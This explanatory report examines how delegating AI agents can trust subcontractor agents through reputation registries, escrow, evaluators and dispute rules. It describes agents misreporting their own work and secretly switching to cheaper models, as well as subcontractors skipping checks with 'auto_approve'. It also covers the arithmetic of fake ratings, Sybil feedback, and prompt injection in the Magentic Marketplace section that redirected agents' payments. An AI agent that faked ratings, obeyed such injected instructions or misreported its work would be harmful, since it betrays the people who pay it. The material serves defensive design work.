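If the invoice subcontractor has registered, the delegator can send the reputation registry feedback after the job. The feedback includes the subcontractor's number, a value, and up to two tags for what the value measures, such as "quality". According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the delegator also specifies how many decimal places the value has, so 975 with one decimal place means 97.5. The delegator can also link to a file that identifies the task and the payment. It can later revoke its entry, which marks the entry as revoked but doesn't remove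 it. Anyone can post a reply, such as to show that the subcontractor gave a refund.

The registry lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and operators. An older version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard also required the agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. That kept out strangers, but a bad subcontractor could have refused to sign for customers who were likely to complain. Without the permission, unhappy customers can always leave feedback, but so can people who were never customers. In one early entry, shown in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), the reviewer gave an agent 80 points and predicted that its approach would "change the industry", but didn't mention a job.

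To read the record, a program specifies the agent, the reviewers to include and, optionally, a tag. The registry returns the number of matching entries and their average.

The validation registry would be more useful to a delegator because its entries come from someone who has checked the work. The subcontractor asks a named validator to examine a job, perhaps by rerunning it or verifying a cryptographic proof, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry operating on the three blockchains it studied up to May 13, 2026.

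### What the registries contained in 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and every piece of feedback on those three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
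| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registered identities are placeholders. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) reports that about 95% of some 34,000 agents on Ethereum had no reviewers by June 9, and that agents rarely rated other agents. Registrations have since grown quickly, but the counts differ. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October, while the private dashboard ASPERN shows 941,317, of which only 22% have a readable description. Neither total is a good guide to how many agents a delegator could hire.

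Much of the feedback appears to be fake. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, here by rating agents from many wallets. To find such groups, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since a company might fund wallets for many genuine customers. But the entries contain little evidence that they are genuine. At least 98.7% of them on each blockchain cite neither a payment nor a task, and on Base 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

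Coordinated feedback can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Many of the flagged ratings look like the output of programs that give one agent after another the same few scores.

The values are also hard to compare. Some reviewers use the tag "review" for a score out of 5 and others for a score out of 100, and more than 700 entries on Base give an agent's revenue in dollars. Quicknode therefore counts only certain tags in its scores and ignores values below 0 or above 100. Another website could calculate a different score from the same entries.

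### The price of a fake score

The registry reports a plain average, so one extreme value can change it completely. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, a single new rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs one rating of 290 to reach 90. An attacker can lower a score the same way. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

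Limiting each rating's value to 100 slows the attack, but it remains cheap. The agent with 20 ratings would need 20 perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost about 5 cents on Base. The typical rated agent would need only one. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which an attacker can't control without posting about as many ratings as everyone else combined. But at Base's prices, matching the 1,552 ratings of the most-rated agent would cost only about $4.

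Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring proof of a payment for each rating. This would stop ratings from strangers, but a subcontractor can hire itself from a second wallet and get its money back, less the transaction fees. Most x402 payments on Base already circulate this way, so such proof would be easy to get. Their other proposals would make an attack more expensive. For example, a reviewer could deposit a stake, or the registry could limit the combined influence of wallets that share a source of funds.

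So far there is little money to steal. The typical agent on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received 70 cents in total. That is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating, and the ratio would be far higher for a $200 invoice job.

### Estimating reliability from honest records

Suppose the delegator has a record it believes, perhaps because it comes from its own past jobs and those of a few partners. If the subcontractor did 48 jobs well and 2 badly, the simplest estimate of its reliability is 48/50, or 96%. This estimate works poorly for short records, since it gives an agent with one good job a reliability of 100%. The usual correction adds one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one:

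(48 + 1) / (50 + 2) ≈ 94%.

This is the average reliability given the record, if the delegator initially considered every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Under the same assumption, there is a 95% probability that the agent's reliability exceeds the value in the last column of the table.

| Good jobs | Bad jobs | Estimate | Lower end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 0 | 86% | 61% |
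| 20 | 0 | 95% | 87% |
| 48 | 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 480 | 20 | 96% | 94% |

A cautious delegator compares the lower ends of the agents' estimated ranges. The agent with 20 perfect jobs has a slightly higher estimate than the one with 48 out of 50, but its range starts slightly lower because there is less evidence for it. Using the lower end instead of the estimate matters most when the delegator picks from a long list. If 100 agents each do 80% of their jobs well, about 33 of them will have a perfect record after five jobs. A delegator that picked the highest average would choose one of these 33, even though they are no better than the others.

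The delegator should also count only jobs similar to the one it is offering. Otherwise, a subcontractor could build up its record on easy, cheap jobs and use it to win difficult ones. Suppose 40 of the 50 jobs were translations, all good, and the other ten were invoice batches, two of them bad. The estimate for another invoice batch is then (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%, with a lower end of about 53%.

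Recent jobs are better evidence than old ones. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a platform where agents rate the services and tools they use. Cairn uses this kind of estimate but gives older ratings less weight and adjusts its scores for how much evidence there is. For example, if ratings lost half their weight every 30 days and all 50 jobs were 60 days old, each would count as a quarter of a job, and the estimate would fall from 94% to about 90%.

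This calculation doesn't help if the ratings are fake. On Base, 500 perfect ratings cost about $1.35 and would raise the lower end of the interval above 99%. The delegator therefore has to decide whose ratings to count before calculating anything.

### What a good name is worth

A record also gives the subcontractor a reason to do good work, if customers pay more for a good reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested this in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*. An established dealer sold matching lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more when they saw the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. In a second test, one or two bad reviews didn't measurably change what buyers would pay a new seller. The experiment covered one dealer and one kind of product, so the 8.1% shouldn't be applied directly to AI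 agents.

Bad reviews seem to hurt established sellers. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative review and shrinking by 8% after it.

If a good reputation were worth 8% to the invoice subcontractor, it could charge $200 where a newcomer could charge only $184. But a subcontractor with a bad reputation can start again under a new name at almost no cost. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. If customers treated newcomers as well as established sellers, anyone could cheat, take a new name and carry on. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, when names are free and people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation.

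In the invoice example, the subcontractor saves $100 by using the cheap model. Suppose the delegator discovers the bad work only after paying, and reports it. The subcontractor can take a new name, but it then has to work for $16 less per job. If it needs seven jobs to become established again, the new name costs it $112, more than it saved. If it needs only five, the new name costs $80 and cheating is profitable. An honest newcomer has to give up the same $112, and the delegator can't exempt it without also exempting the cheat.

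Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which has the same effect as the low-paid jobs but takes less time. The other is a free name that can't be replaced, because a trusted organization gives each person only one. That would be harder for AI agents, since one person can legitimately run hundreds of them. The organization would have to identify the owner instead of the agent.

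### When one job is worth more than the name

A subcontractor can build up an excellent record honestly and then cheat when enough money is at stake. Suppose cheating on one job brings it an extra gain *G*, and the cheating appears on its record with probability *d*. If its good name is worth *V* in future business, it has a financial reason to stay honest only if

*G* ≤ *d* × *V*.

If the subcontractor earns a profit of $80 per job and has a 90% chance of getting another job after each one, it can expect nine more jobs, so its future business is worth $720. If its cheating were always exposed and it could never return afterward, it would not cheat for any gain up to $720. But if it can return under a new name, it loses only the $112 that the new name costs. That loss deters it from using the cheap model, which saves $100, only if at least nine in ten cases of cheating appear on its record.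 The loss is far too small to deter it from diverting a $50,000 payment.

A delegator that relies on reputation needs to limit what the subcontractor could gain by cheating on each job. Limiting the fee isn't enough, because a $200 job that gives access to a bank account can be far more tempting to cheat on than a $2,000 job that doesn't. If the delegator can't reduce the temptation, it also needs a stake or escrow.

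Reputation also stops discouraging bad work when the subcontractor plans to leave. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received negative reviews at a higher rate shortly before they left than over their whole time on the site. The sellers may have stopped making an effort, or the bad reviews may have driven them out. With ERC-8004, an owner who wants to leave can sell the agent's identity. The prospect of a sale may keep the owner honest until then, but the buyer may want the good reputation only to exploit it. The delegator should start a new record when the owner changes, unless the transfer is part of the initial registration. One platform's account, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them.

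Even a limit per job can fail if the subcontractor cheats several delegators at once. If ten delegators each give it an invoice batch on the same day, it can save $1,000 by using the cheap model for all ten and lose only the reputation attached to one name.

Zhang and colleagues' proposed payment system, AgentValve, deals with this by limiting the total. Each participant states how many dollars of trust it extends to others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of participants with enough trust left. Suppose a delegator extends $300 to a partner, and the partner extends $200 to the invoice subcontractor. The delegator can then pay the subcontractor $200, but this uses up the partner's $200, so nobody else can pay the subcontractor through the partner until the delegator reports on the job. A positive or neutral report restores the $200, while a negative one removes it permanently.

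Creating fake identities doesn't raise the limit on what honest participants can lose. If they extend two links of $10 each to a group of fakes, they can lose at most $20 through those links, even if the fakes claim to trust one another with thousands of dollars. The limit held in Zhang and colleagues' simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities. A newcomer without customers has to pay a fee for its first link, similar to Friedman and Resnick's entry fee.

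Malicious customers could use false complaints to destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve makes them earn the ability to complain by paying honest suppliers and rating them well. If chains can have at most four links, each dollar they pay this way can destroy at most three dollars of that trust.

AgentValve needs a set of honest participants to start the network. It also doesn't evaluate the work, so a subcontractor can still earn trust with good jobs and then cheat, but the subcontractor's customers can't lose more than they chose to risk. A typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents to process, which is small for a $200 batch but more than the amount of many x402 payments.

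### A name without a fixed model

An AI subcontractor's earlier results are weaker evidence of how it will perform once it switches models, and its public record may not show the switch. In a developers' forum discussion titled *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the standard doesn't make the model part of the agent's identity. A subcontractor with 48 good jobs on its record will still have them there tomorrow if it switches to a cheaper model tonight. Giving old ratings less weight doesn't help, because ratings from just before the switch still count almost in full.

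The delegator could start a new record whenever the subcontractor changes its model, much as BOINC keeps a separate count for each version of a program. This would be too strict if the new model is usually better. The delegator could instead count each earlier job as a tenth of one, which would lower the estimate for 48 good jobs out of 50 from 94% to 83%. Since the subcontractor may not announce the change, the delegator should include a few known-answer tasks in every batch, however good the record is.

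One supplier can also operate under many names. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the registered agents, and one transaction registered 182 agents. A delegator that hires two well-rated agents to check each other may therefore be paying for the same model twice, so it should first test whether they make the same mistakes.

### How agents choose between offers

A good record is useful only if the delegator takes it into account. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, describes a simulated market where customers' agents searched for restaurants and contractors, exchanged messages with them and accepted an offer. The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In a real market, where offers differ in quality, this habit would reward the fastest subcontractor instead of the best one.

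More choice often made outcomes worse. When the researchers raised the number of search results from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw.

Some businesses in the simulation invented credentials, such as an award nomination or 50,000 satisfied customers. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these claims, but GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. Instructions hidden in a business's description sometimes led the weaker models to send all their payments to that business.

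The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may choose more carefully. The agents also couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so the simulation doesn't show how they would use a real record. Still, the delegator can avoid the problem with first offers by having an ordinary program collect offers until a deadline, discard those from agents with poor records, and shuffle the rest before a model compares them.

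### Trusting a familiar name

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a displayed name affects a delegating agent after it has chosen its subcontractors. In each of 1,890 tasks, a delegator could assign work to four subcontractors. One had a harmful goal or ignored risks, while the other three tried to help the user. The delegator saw labels, some of them false, that showed each subcontractor's model, its quality tier, or whether it belonged to the delegator's own model family.

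In one task, a user asked for help freeing disk space with an installed cleaning tool, which actually deleted every cache folder. The delegator gave the job to a subcontractor falsely labeled as a member of the delegator's own model family, and had another subcontractor check the work only after the files were gone.

The delegators obtained the risky subcontractor's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined what the delegator did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the researchers also changed some of the models behind the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

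The delegators also tended to stick with a bad choice, acting on the risky response in 72% of cases on average even when another subcontractor's evidence contradicted it. The rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% for Kimi K3 when both ran in the same agent program. Corrections from a different model family worked better. The delegator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks after one of these, compared with 24% after a correction from its own family.

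Mao and colleagues tried three defenses with one model, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs. They hid the labels, proved to the delegator that the labels were genuine, or made the delegator check the work before acting. The table shows how much harm was left at the end, and higher scores are worse.

| Agent program | No defense | Labels hidden | Labels proved genuine | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
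| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving the labels genuine increased the harm in all three programs. A proof of identity shows who did the work, but the delegators seem to have treated it as a reason to trust the work. Mao and colleagues conclude that hiding the labels helped most consistently, because it improved 20 of their 24 measurements. But it reduced final harm in only one of the three programs, so it is not enough to keep a delegator safe.

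Hiding the subcontractor's identity from the model that checks a deliverable is still an easy precaution. The delegator needs the subcontractor's name and record to decide whether to hire it, how much to risk and how often to audit. The model that checks the invoice table needs only the table, the scans and the specification, and it can't favor a well-known subcontractor without information about who did the work.

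## Escrow, refused payment and disputes

Escrow can get the delegator its money back, unlike a bad entry on the subcontractor's record, because the fee stays locked until somebody decides whether the work is good. The two sides have to agree on who decides and on what happens if one of them objects.

### One job through the Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for holding and releasing money when people or agents hire an agent. In the paper's example, Andy tells his assistant agent to find someone to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline, for a fee of 50 cents. The agent it finds asks for $2, and Andy's side accepts. Both sides sign a hash of the agreement, which sets out the task, the deadlines, the acceptance criteria and how the evaluator will judge the result. Every later step must refer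 to that hash, so neither side can change the terms.

The assistant then locks the $2 fee in escrow. The subcontractor exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt as evidence. The evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement and records a pass or a fail. The escrow pays the $2 to the subcontractor after a pass and returns it to Andy after a fail.

Escrow protects only the fee. Andy also has to hand over the $10 before there is any result to judge, and a dishonest subcontractor would give up the $2 fee to keep it. ARS therefore handles the client's money separately and offers insurance for it. An underwriter, the party that insures the job, estimates the risk and sets the terms. Here it asks Andy for a 20-cent premium and the subcontractor for $1 of collateral, which the subcontractor can lose if the job fails. The system releases the $10 only if the assistant and either Andy or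 the underwriter approve. If the money goes missing in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy up to the policy's limit.

If the underwriter turns the job down or the subcontractor refuses to post collateral, the job stops unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. An assistant agent therefore can't send its owner's money uninsured on its own authority.

Escrow alone is enough for the invoice transcription because the delegator hands over scans but no money. An agent hired to pay the invoices would also need the insurance.

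### What the insurance costs

In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the underwriter asks for more collateral as the estimated probability of failure *p* rises. The premium is

*p* × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + margin),

where the margin covers the underwriter's costs and profit. With one of the collateral rules they tested and a margin of 20%, the terms for a $1,000 payment would be:

| Estimated chance of failure | Collateral from the subcontractor | Premium from the client |
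|---|---|---|
| 2% | $142 | $21 |
| 10% | $269 | $88 |
| 20% | $500 | $120 |
| 50% | $953 | $28 |

The premium falls again for the riskiest jobs because the collateral covers nearly the whole loss. A subcontractor that must post $953 in collateral to handle $1,000 may well refuse the job.

The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter estimated risks correctly and added no margin, clients insured 45% of jobs, and their losses from failures were 61% lower than in a market without insurance. With a margin of 100%, they insured only 13% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower. The collateral also prevented 12% to 23% of failures, because the simulated subcontractors were less willing to take jobs that required more of it.

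The underwriter lost $1,412 with no margin and earned $9,431 with a 60% margin. A premium without a margin equals the expected loss, so the underwriter should break even on average. A loss this small could easily be due to chance, though Hua and colleagues take it as evidence that a margin is necessary. Poor estimates caused a much larger loss. When the researchers made the underwriter overlook every failure, its premium fell to zero, clients took the insurance for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter lost $67,483.

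The reductions in loss don't account for the premiums that clients paid, so they overstate the benefit. The simulation doesn't use failure rates from a real market or test the escrow for fees. It also assumes that everyone learns each job's true outcome, while a real underwriter would depend on the evaluator's verdict.

Some insurance for AI agents already exists. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a certification standard for agents with audits and liability cover (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, *RAILS*, 2026). Under its policies, too, someone has to establish that a covered failure happened.

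### Who decides, and on what evidence

ARS leaves the parties to agree on an evaluator and a method, but *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum, requires the delegator to name one evaluator when it creates the job. Once the subcontractor has submitted its work, only that evaluator can approve or refuse it. The evaluator can be an outside agent, a program that checks a proof, or the delegator itself.

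The ERC-8183 contract stores only a reference to the deliverable, such as a hash, and the evaluator doesn't have to give a reason for its decision. If the evaluator does nothing before the job expires, the delegator can reclaim the money, however good the work is. A delegator that acts as its own evaluator can therefore take the invoice table and get its money back by letting the job expire.

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), an internet draft that expired in September, leaves the decision to a separate verifier, which can be a program, a language model or a person. The verifier signs a pass or a fail, and the marketplace then pays the subcontractor or refunds the buyer. If the verifier doesn't answer within the time limit, 30 minutes by default, the money stays locked until a person decides, which is fairer to the subcontractor than an automatic refund.

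However, the subcontractor can use its delivery message to tell the verifier what to look for. It can also include an "auto_approve" setting, which skips the automated check and relies on the subcontractor's own word. A delegator using VCAP should define the check in the agreement and refuse any job with automatic approval.

RAILS, the system that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, uses a panel of verifiers and sorts evidence into six classes. The weakest is the subcontractor's unsigned word, followed by its signed statement. A witness's signature and a receipt from an uninvolved outside system are stronger, and RAILS doesn't rank one above the other. Attestations from secure hardware come next, and cryptographic proofs are the strongest. The parties choose a minimum class in advance, and verifiers' votes based on weaker evidence don't count.

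In one of their examples, a shopping agent has to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for at most $60. It buys a 65-watt charger for $45 from an approved shop and reports that the charger matches the request. The payment is valid, and the shop has shipped exactly what the agent ordered. A language model reads the agent's report and approves the job, but its vote doesn't count because the report is too weak as evidence. Another verifier compares a third party's product specification with the agreement and finds that the wattage is wrong. The verdict stays provisional for a set period, during which either side can appeal with new evidence.

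| Design | Who decides | Evidence required | If nobody reaches a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | An evaluator under the agreed procedure | Whatever the signed agreement requires | Depends on the agreement |
| ERC-8183 | One evaluator, possibly the delegator | None | The delegator gets a refund |
| VCAP | A verifier registered with the marketplace | The verifier's signed result and log, or the subcontractor's word under automatic approval | The money stays locked until a person decides |
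| RAILS | A panel of verifiers | Evidence of at least the agreed class | The job closes as unverifiable |

If fixed conditions fully describe good work, a program can decide whether to release payment. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes an escrow that pays out once evidence of the work meets such conditions.

### When a delegator may refuse to pay

A refusal is fair only if the work fails a criterion that the subcontractor knew about before starting. Suppose the invoice contract allows at most two errors in a random sample of 80 records, and the delegator finds five. The delegator should name the five records and show each scan next to the delivered value, so that the subcontractor or an evaluator can check the claim in a few minutes.

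The delegator also has to show that it drew the sample at random. Otherwise it could check all 1,000 records and pick the 80 worst. One solution is to draw the sample using a secret number and send the subcontractor a hash of that number before delivery. When the delegator later reveals the number, the subcontractor can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. If the evidence reveals any known-answer tasks, the delegator should replace them.

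The subcontractor should normally get one chance to repair the work, as sellers of goods often do under US commercial law. Repairing the work usually costs it less than losing the fee. Redoing the whole table would cost another $120 and leave it with a $40 loss on the job, compared with a $120 loss if it went unpaid. A delegator has little reason to offer this chance after clear fraud, such as a deliberately altered account number.

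If the subcontractor delivers only part of the work, the delegator should pay for the part it can use. If the full price is $200 for 1,000 records and 700 are good, a proportional payment would be $140. But the subcontractor may have left out the hardest invoices. If another supplier charges 40 cents each for the missing 300, finishing the table costs $120, and the delegator should pay the subcontractor only $80 to keep the total at $200. The contract should state which calculation applies.

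ARS, ERC-8183 and VCAP either release the whole fee or refund all of it, while RAILS allows partial release. In the developers' forum discussion of ERC-8183, one participant objected that rejections are final even when a minor revision would have fixed the work, and suggested letting a rejected job reopen. A delegator can get around both problems by splitting the invoices into ten jobs of 100 for $20 each, then paying for the good batches and refusing the bad ones. A subcontractor that isn't paid for the first batch can stop after spending $12.

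### When the buyer alone decides

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay people small sums for short online tasks, a company can reject a submission and pay nothing, even though it already has the work. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate. Many companies accept only workers with a high rate, so a worker can lose future jobs as well as the payment because of one unfair rejection. Amazon generally leaves the two sides to settle disputes themselves. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a tool that lets workers warn each other about companies that treat them badly.

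A delegator that is also the evaluator of an ERC-8183 job has the same power. Honest subcontractors will raise their prices to cover that risk or leave. If one in ten good tables goes unpaid, the invoice subcontractor has to charge about $222 instead of $200 to keep its average profit of $80. If four in ten go unpaid and the price stays at $200, it earns no profit on average.

ERC-8183 contracts should publish who rejected each job, so that before accepting a job, a subcontractor can look up how often the delegator refuses to pay. But a delegator, like a subcontractor, can escape a bad record by taking a new name. For a job worth disputing, the subcontractor should insist on an evaluator that the delegator doesn't control.

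### Payment that becomes final unless challenged

Paying an evaluator to examine every job is wasteful if most work is good. Another participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* argued that payment should be the default, because challenges should be rare in a healthy market. Under this proposal, a waiting period starts when the subcontractor delivers the work. The escrow pays when the period ends unless the delegator objects, and an evaluator examines the work only after an objection.

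To discourage groundless objections, the delegator has to deposit a bond, which it loses if the evaluator rules against it. Suppose it could recover the $200 fee, would lose a $50 bond on defeat, and has to spend $10 on its case either way. If its chance of winning is *w*, a challenge pays when

*w* × $200 > (1 − *w*) × $50 + $10, that is, when *w* > 24%.

The same calculation with other amounts shows how to set the bond:

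| Fee to recover | Bond | Cost of the challenge | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0 | $10 | 5% |
| $200 | $50 | $10 | 24% |
| $200 | $200 | $10 | 52.5% |
| $200 | $50 | $150 | 80% |
| $20 | $50 | $10 | 86% |
| $20 | $5 | $1 | 24% |

Without a bond, a delegator could profit from challenging good work. If the evaluator wrongly rejects one good table in ten, a delegator who makes a groundless challenge gains $10 on average without a bond, but loses $35 on average with the $50 bond. If the evaluator wrongly rejected more than 24% of good tables, the $50 bond would not be enough to deter groundless challenges.

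If the bond is too high, delegators have little reason to dispute bad work. In the fifth row, the delegator has split the job into $20 batches but kept the old bond and costs, so it needs an 86% chance of winning for a dispute to be worthwhile. A subcontractor could deliver mediocre batches and expect few challenges. Smaller jobs therefore need smaller bonds and cheaper rulings, which is one reason to use automated evaluators for small disputes.

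Unreliable rulings also weaken random audits. In the earlier example without a stake, the delegator had to audit 51% of batches to make cheating unprofitable. If it wins only 80% of its justified challenges, it has to audit about 63%.

The waiting period should be long enough for the delegator to inspect the work but no longer, because the subcontractor has already spent $120 and is waiting to be paid. A day or two would be plenty for a sample of 80 records. The money should stay in escrow during this period, because an anonymous subcontractor could take a provisional payment and disappear. Faults that surface months later need a warranty instead.

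This arrangement reverses the effect of silence under ERC-8183. If the delegator's software crashes, the subcontractor gets paid for work that nobody has checked. Parties using ERC-8183 could still set up this arrangement, because their evaluator can be a program that approves the work after three days without a challenge.

### Who rules on a dispute

An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision the parties agree in advance to accept. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which provides arbitration, launched the Legal Context Protocol with the technology company Integra Ledger on June 24, 2026. According to The Paypers' *AAA and Integra Ledger launch agentic commerce legal protocol*, the protocol's developers want to give deals between agents the verifiable terms, defined jurisdiction and clear path to recourse that such deals lack. Four Pillars, a research firm, describes the protocol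 as a record of the terms, the governing law and the procedure for disputes.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) adds that the protocol halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. For example, a person who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. The protocol gives an arbitrator a reliable copy of the contract, but it doesn't determine whether the work was good.

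The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes* announces a panel of arbitrators for disputes over blockchains and the programs that run on them, which could include escrow contracts. But human arbitrators are probably too expensive for a $200 job. Even if one cost only $150, the delegator would need the 80% chance of winning shown in the table.

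An AI arbitrator could lower that cost. The AAA introduced one for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. It launched in September 2025 (Law360, *The AI Arbitrator*, 2025). Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026) explains that the tool summarizes the case and drafts a decision for review. A human arbitrator supervises the process. The tool's original scope doesn't cover invoice disputes, although they also depend only on documents.

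Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, wants to settle disputes about agents' work on its Arc blockchain. In October 2026, its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system in which AI jurors or arbitrators, together with human arbitrators, would decide whether to release payment. The system is still a plan, and Allaire didn't describe it as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*.

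### Bribed and mistaken evaluators

A subcontractor that can't produce good work might bribe the evaluator to approve bad work. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work, and that ERC-8183 provides no way to appeal. For valuable jobs, they recommend an evaluator that has a good reputation or has put up a stake.

A reply in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes that evaluators post a stake, wait through a warm-up period before working, and receive jobs at random, with more jobs going to those with larger stakes. Random selection keeps the delegator from picking a friend. But the stake has to be large. Under Sun and colleagues' rule for evaluators' deposits, if an evaluator has a 10% chance of losing its stake for a false approval, the stake must exceed $2,000 to deter a bribe when the fee is $200.

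An ERC-8183 job has a named evaluator from the start, so the subcontractor can try to bribe the evaluator at any point during the job. It would be safer to name a program as the evaluator and have it choose the judge after delivery.

Honest evaluators also make mistakes, especially when they have little evidence. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine language models as judges on 180 artificial cases in June 2026. Some cases came in pairs with the same task, fix and wording, but the work in one of them had a hidden defect. No model approved the good work in these pairs more often than the defective work. When the only evidence was an agent's own report, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 96.7% of defective work and Mistral Large 86.7%. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, approved none of it, but they approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work in the test.

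With the RAILS evidence rule, false approvals fell to zero for all nine models. This follows from the rule's design, which ignores every verdict that rests on the agent's own report. Honest subcontractors also go unpaid unless they supply stronger evidence. The rule also relies on each verifier to disclose truthfully what it based its verdict on. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a bribed verifier could lie about this once without getting caught. They hope to detect repeated lies by rotating verifiers and auditing a sample of past verdicts.

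Some developers would use more judges instead. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* called a single AI evaluator "a single point of failure" and described a system in which at least three models have to agree. In that developer's own test, models from three companies were unanimous on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 difficult ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't establish that the models were right. Adding judges also doesn't help if the defect doesn't show in the evidence.

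The invoice dispute is easier because the evaluator can see the scans. If the delegator names five wrong records, comparing all five with their scans costs $2.50. The subcontractor can choose a second evaluator to repeat the comparison for another $2.50, so bribing the first evaluator would gain the delegator nothing unless it could also bribe the second.

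## Chains of subcontractors and the decision to call a human

A subcontractor can hire its own subcontractors, so a delegator may receive work from an agent it has no contract with. Google DeepMind's delegation framework, which Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026, proposes who should check such work and when an agent should stop and ask a person. It reports no experiment, so any test of its rules has to rely on arithmetic and other people's data.

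### Splitting a job into parts that someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues' rule, contract-first decomposition, is to split a task until someone can check each part. It applies to results that are subjective, or too expensive or complicated to verify.

Suppose a business owner tells an agent to pay the month's suppliers. Nobody can verify in one step that the agent has paid them correctly, but the agent can split off parts that can be checked separately. It can compare the transcribed invoices with the scans, and a program can match the invoices to orders. The agent may also have to decide whether to pay for goods that arrived damaged. Splitting that decision further won't turn it into a question of fact, so the agent should assign it to a person when it draws up the plan.

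Every part can pass its check while the whole job fails. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice and the copies go to different subcontractors, both may transcribe it perfectly and the business pays twice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists the lack of a check against the user's overall task as a risk factor. The delegator should therefore run one check on the whole job itself, such as searching all the tables for repeated invoice numbers.

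### Who checks whom

Let A be the business's agent, B the transcription subcontractor, and C a specialist that B hires for the 300 handwritten invoices. A has a contract with B, and B has one with C, but A has none with C. B may not even want A to know who C is. Under the framework, the checking moves up the chain one link at a time:

1. C delivers its 300 records to B.
2. B checks them and signs an attestation, a statement of what C did and how well.
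3. B adds its own 700 records and sends everything to A, including the attestation.
4. A checks B's own work, then checks the evidence that B properly verified C's.

A then relies on B's ability to check, which a signature alone can't establish. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's checking process. In the invoice example, A holds the scans, so it can more easily include C's records in its own random sample. A needs the attestation mainly when it can't inspect C's work, perhaps because C handled confidential data.

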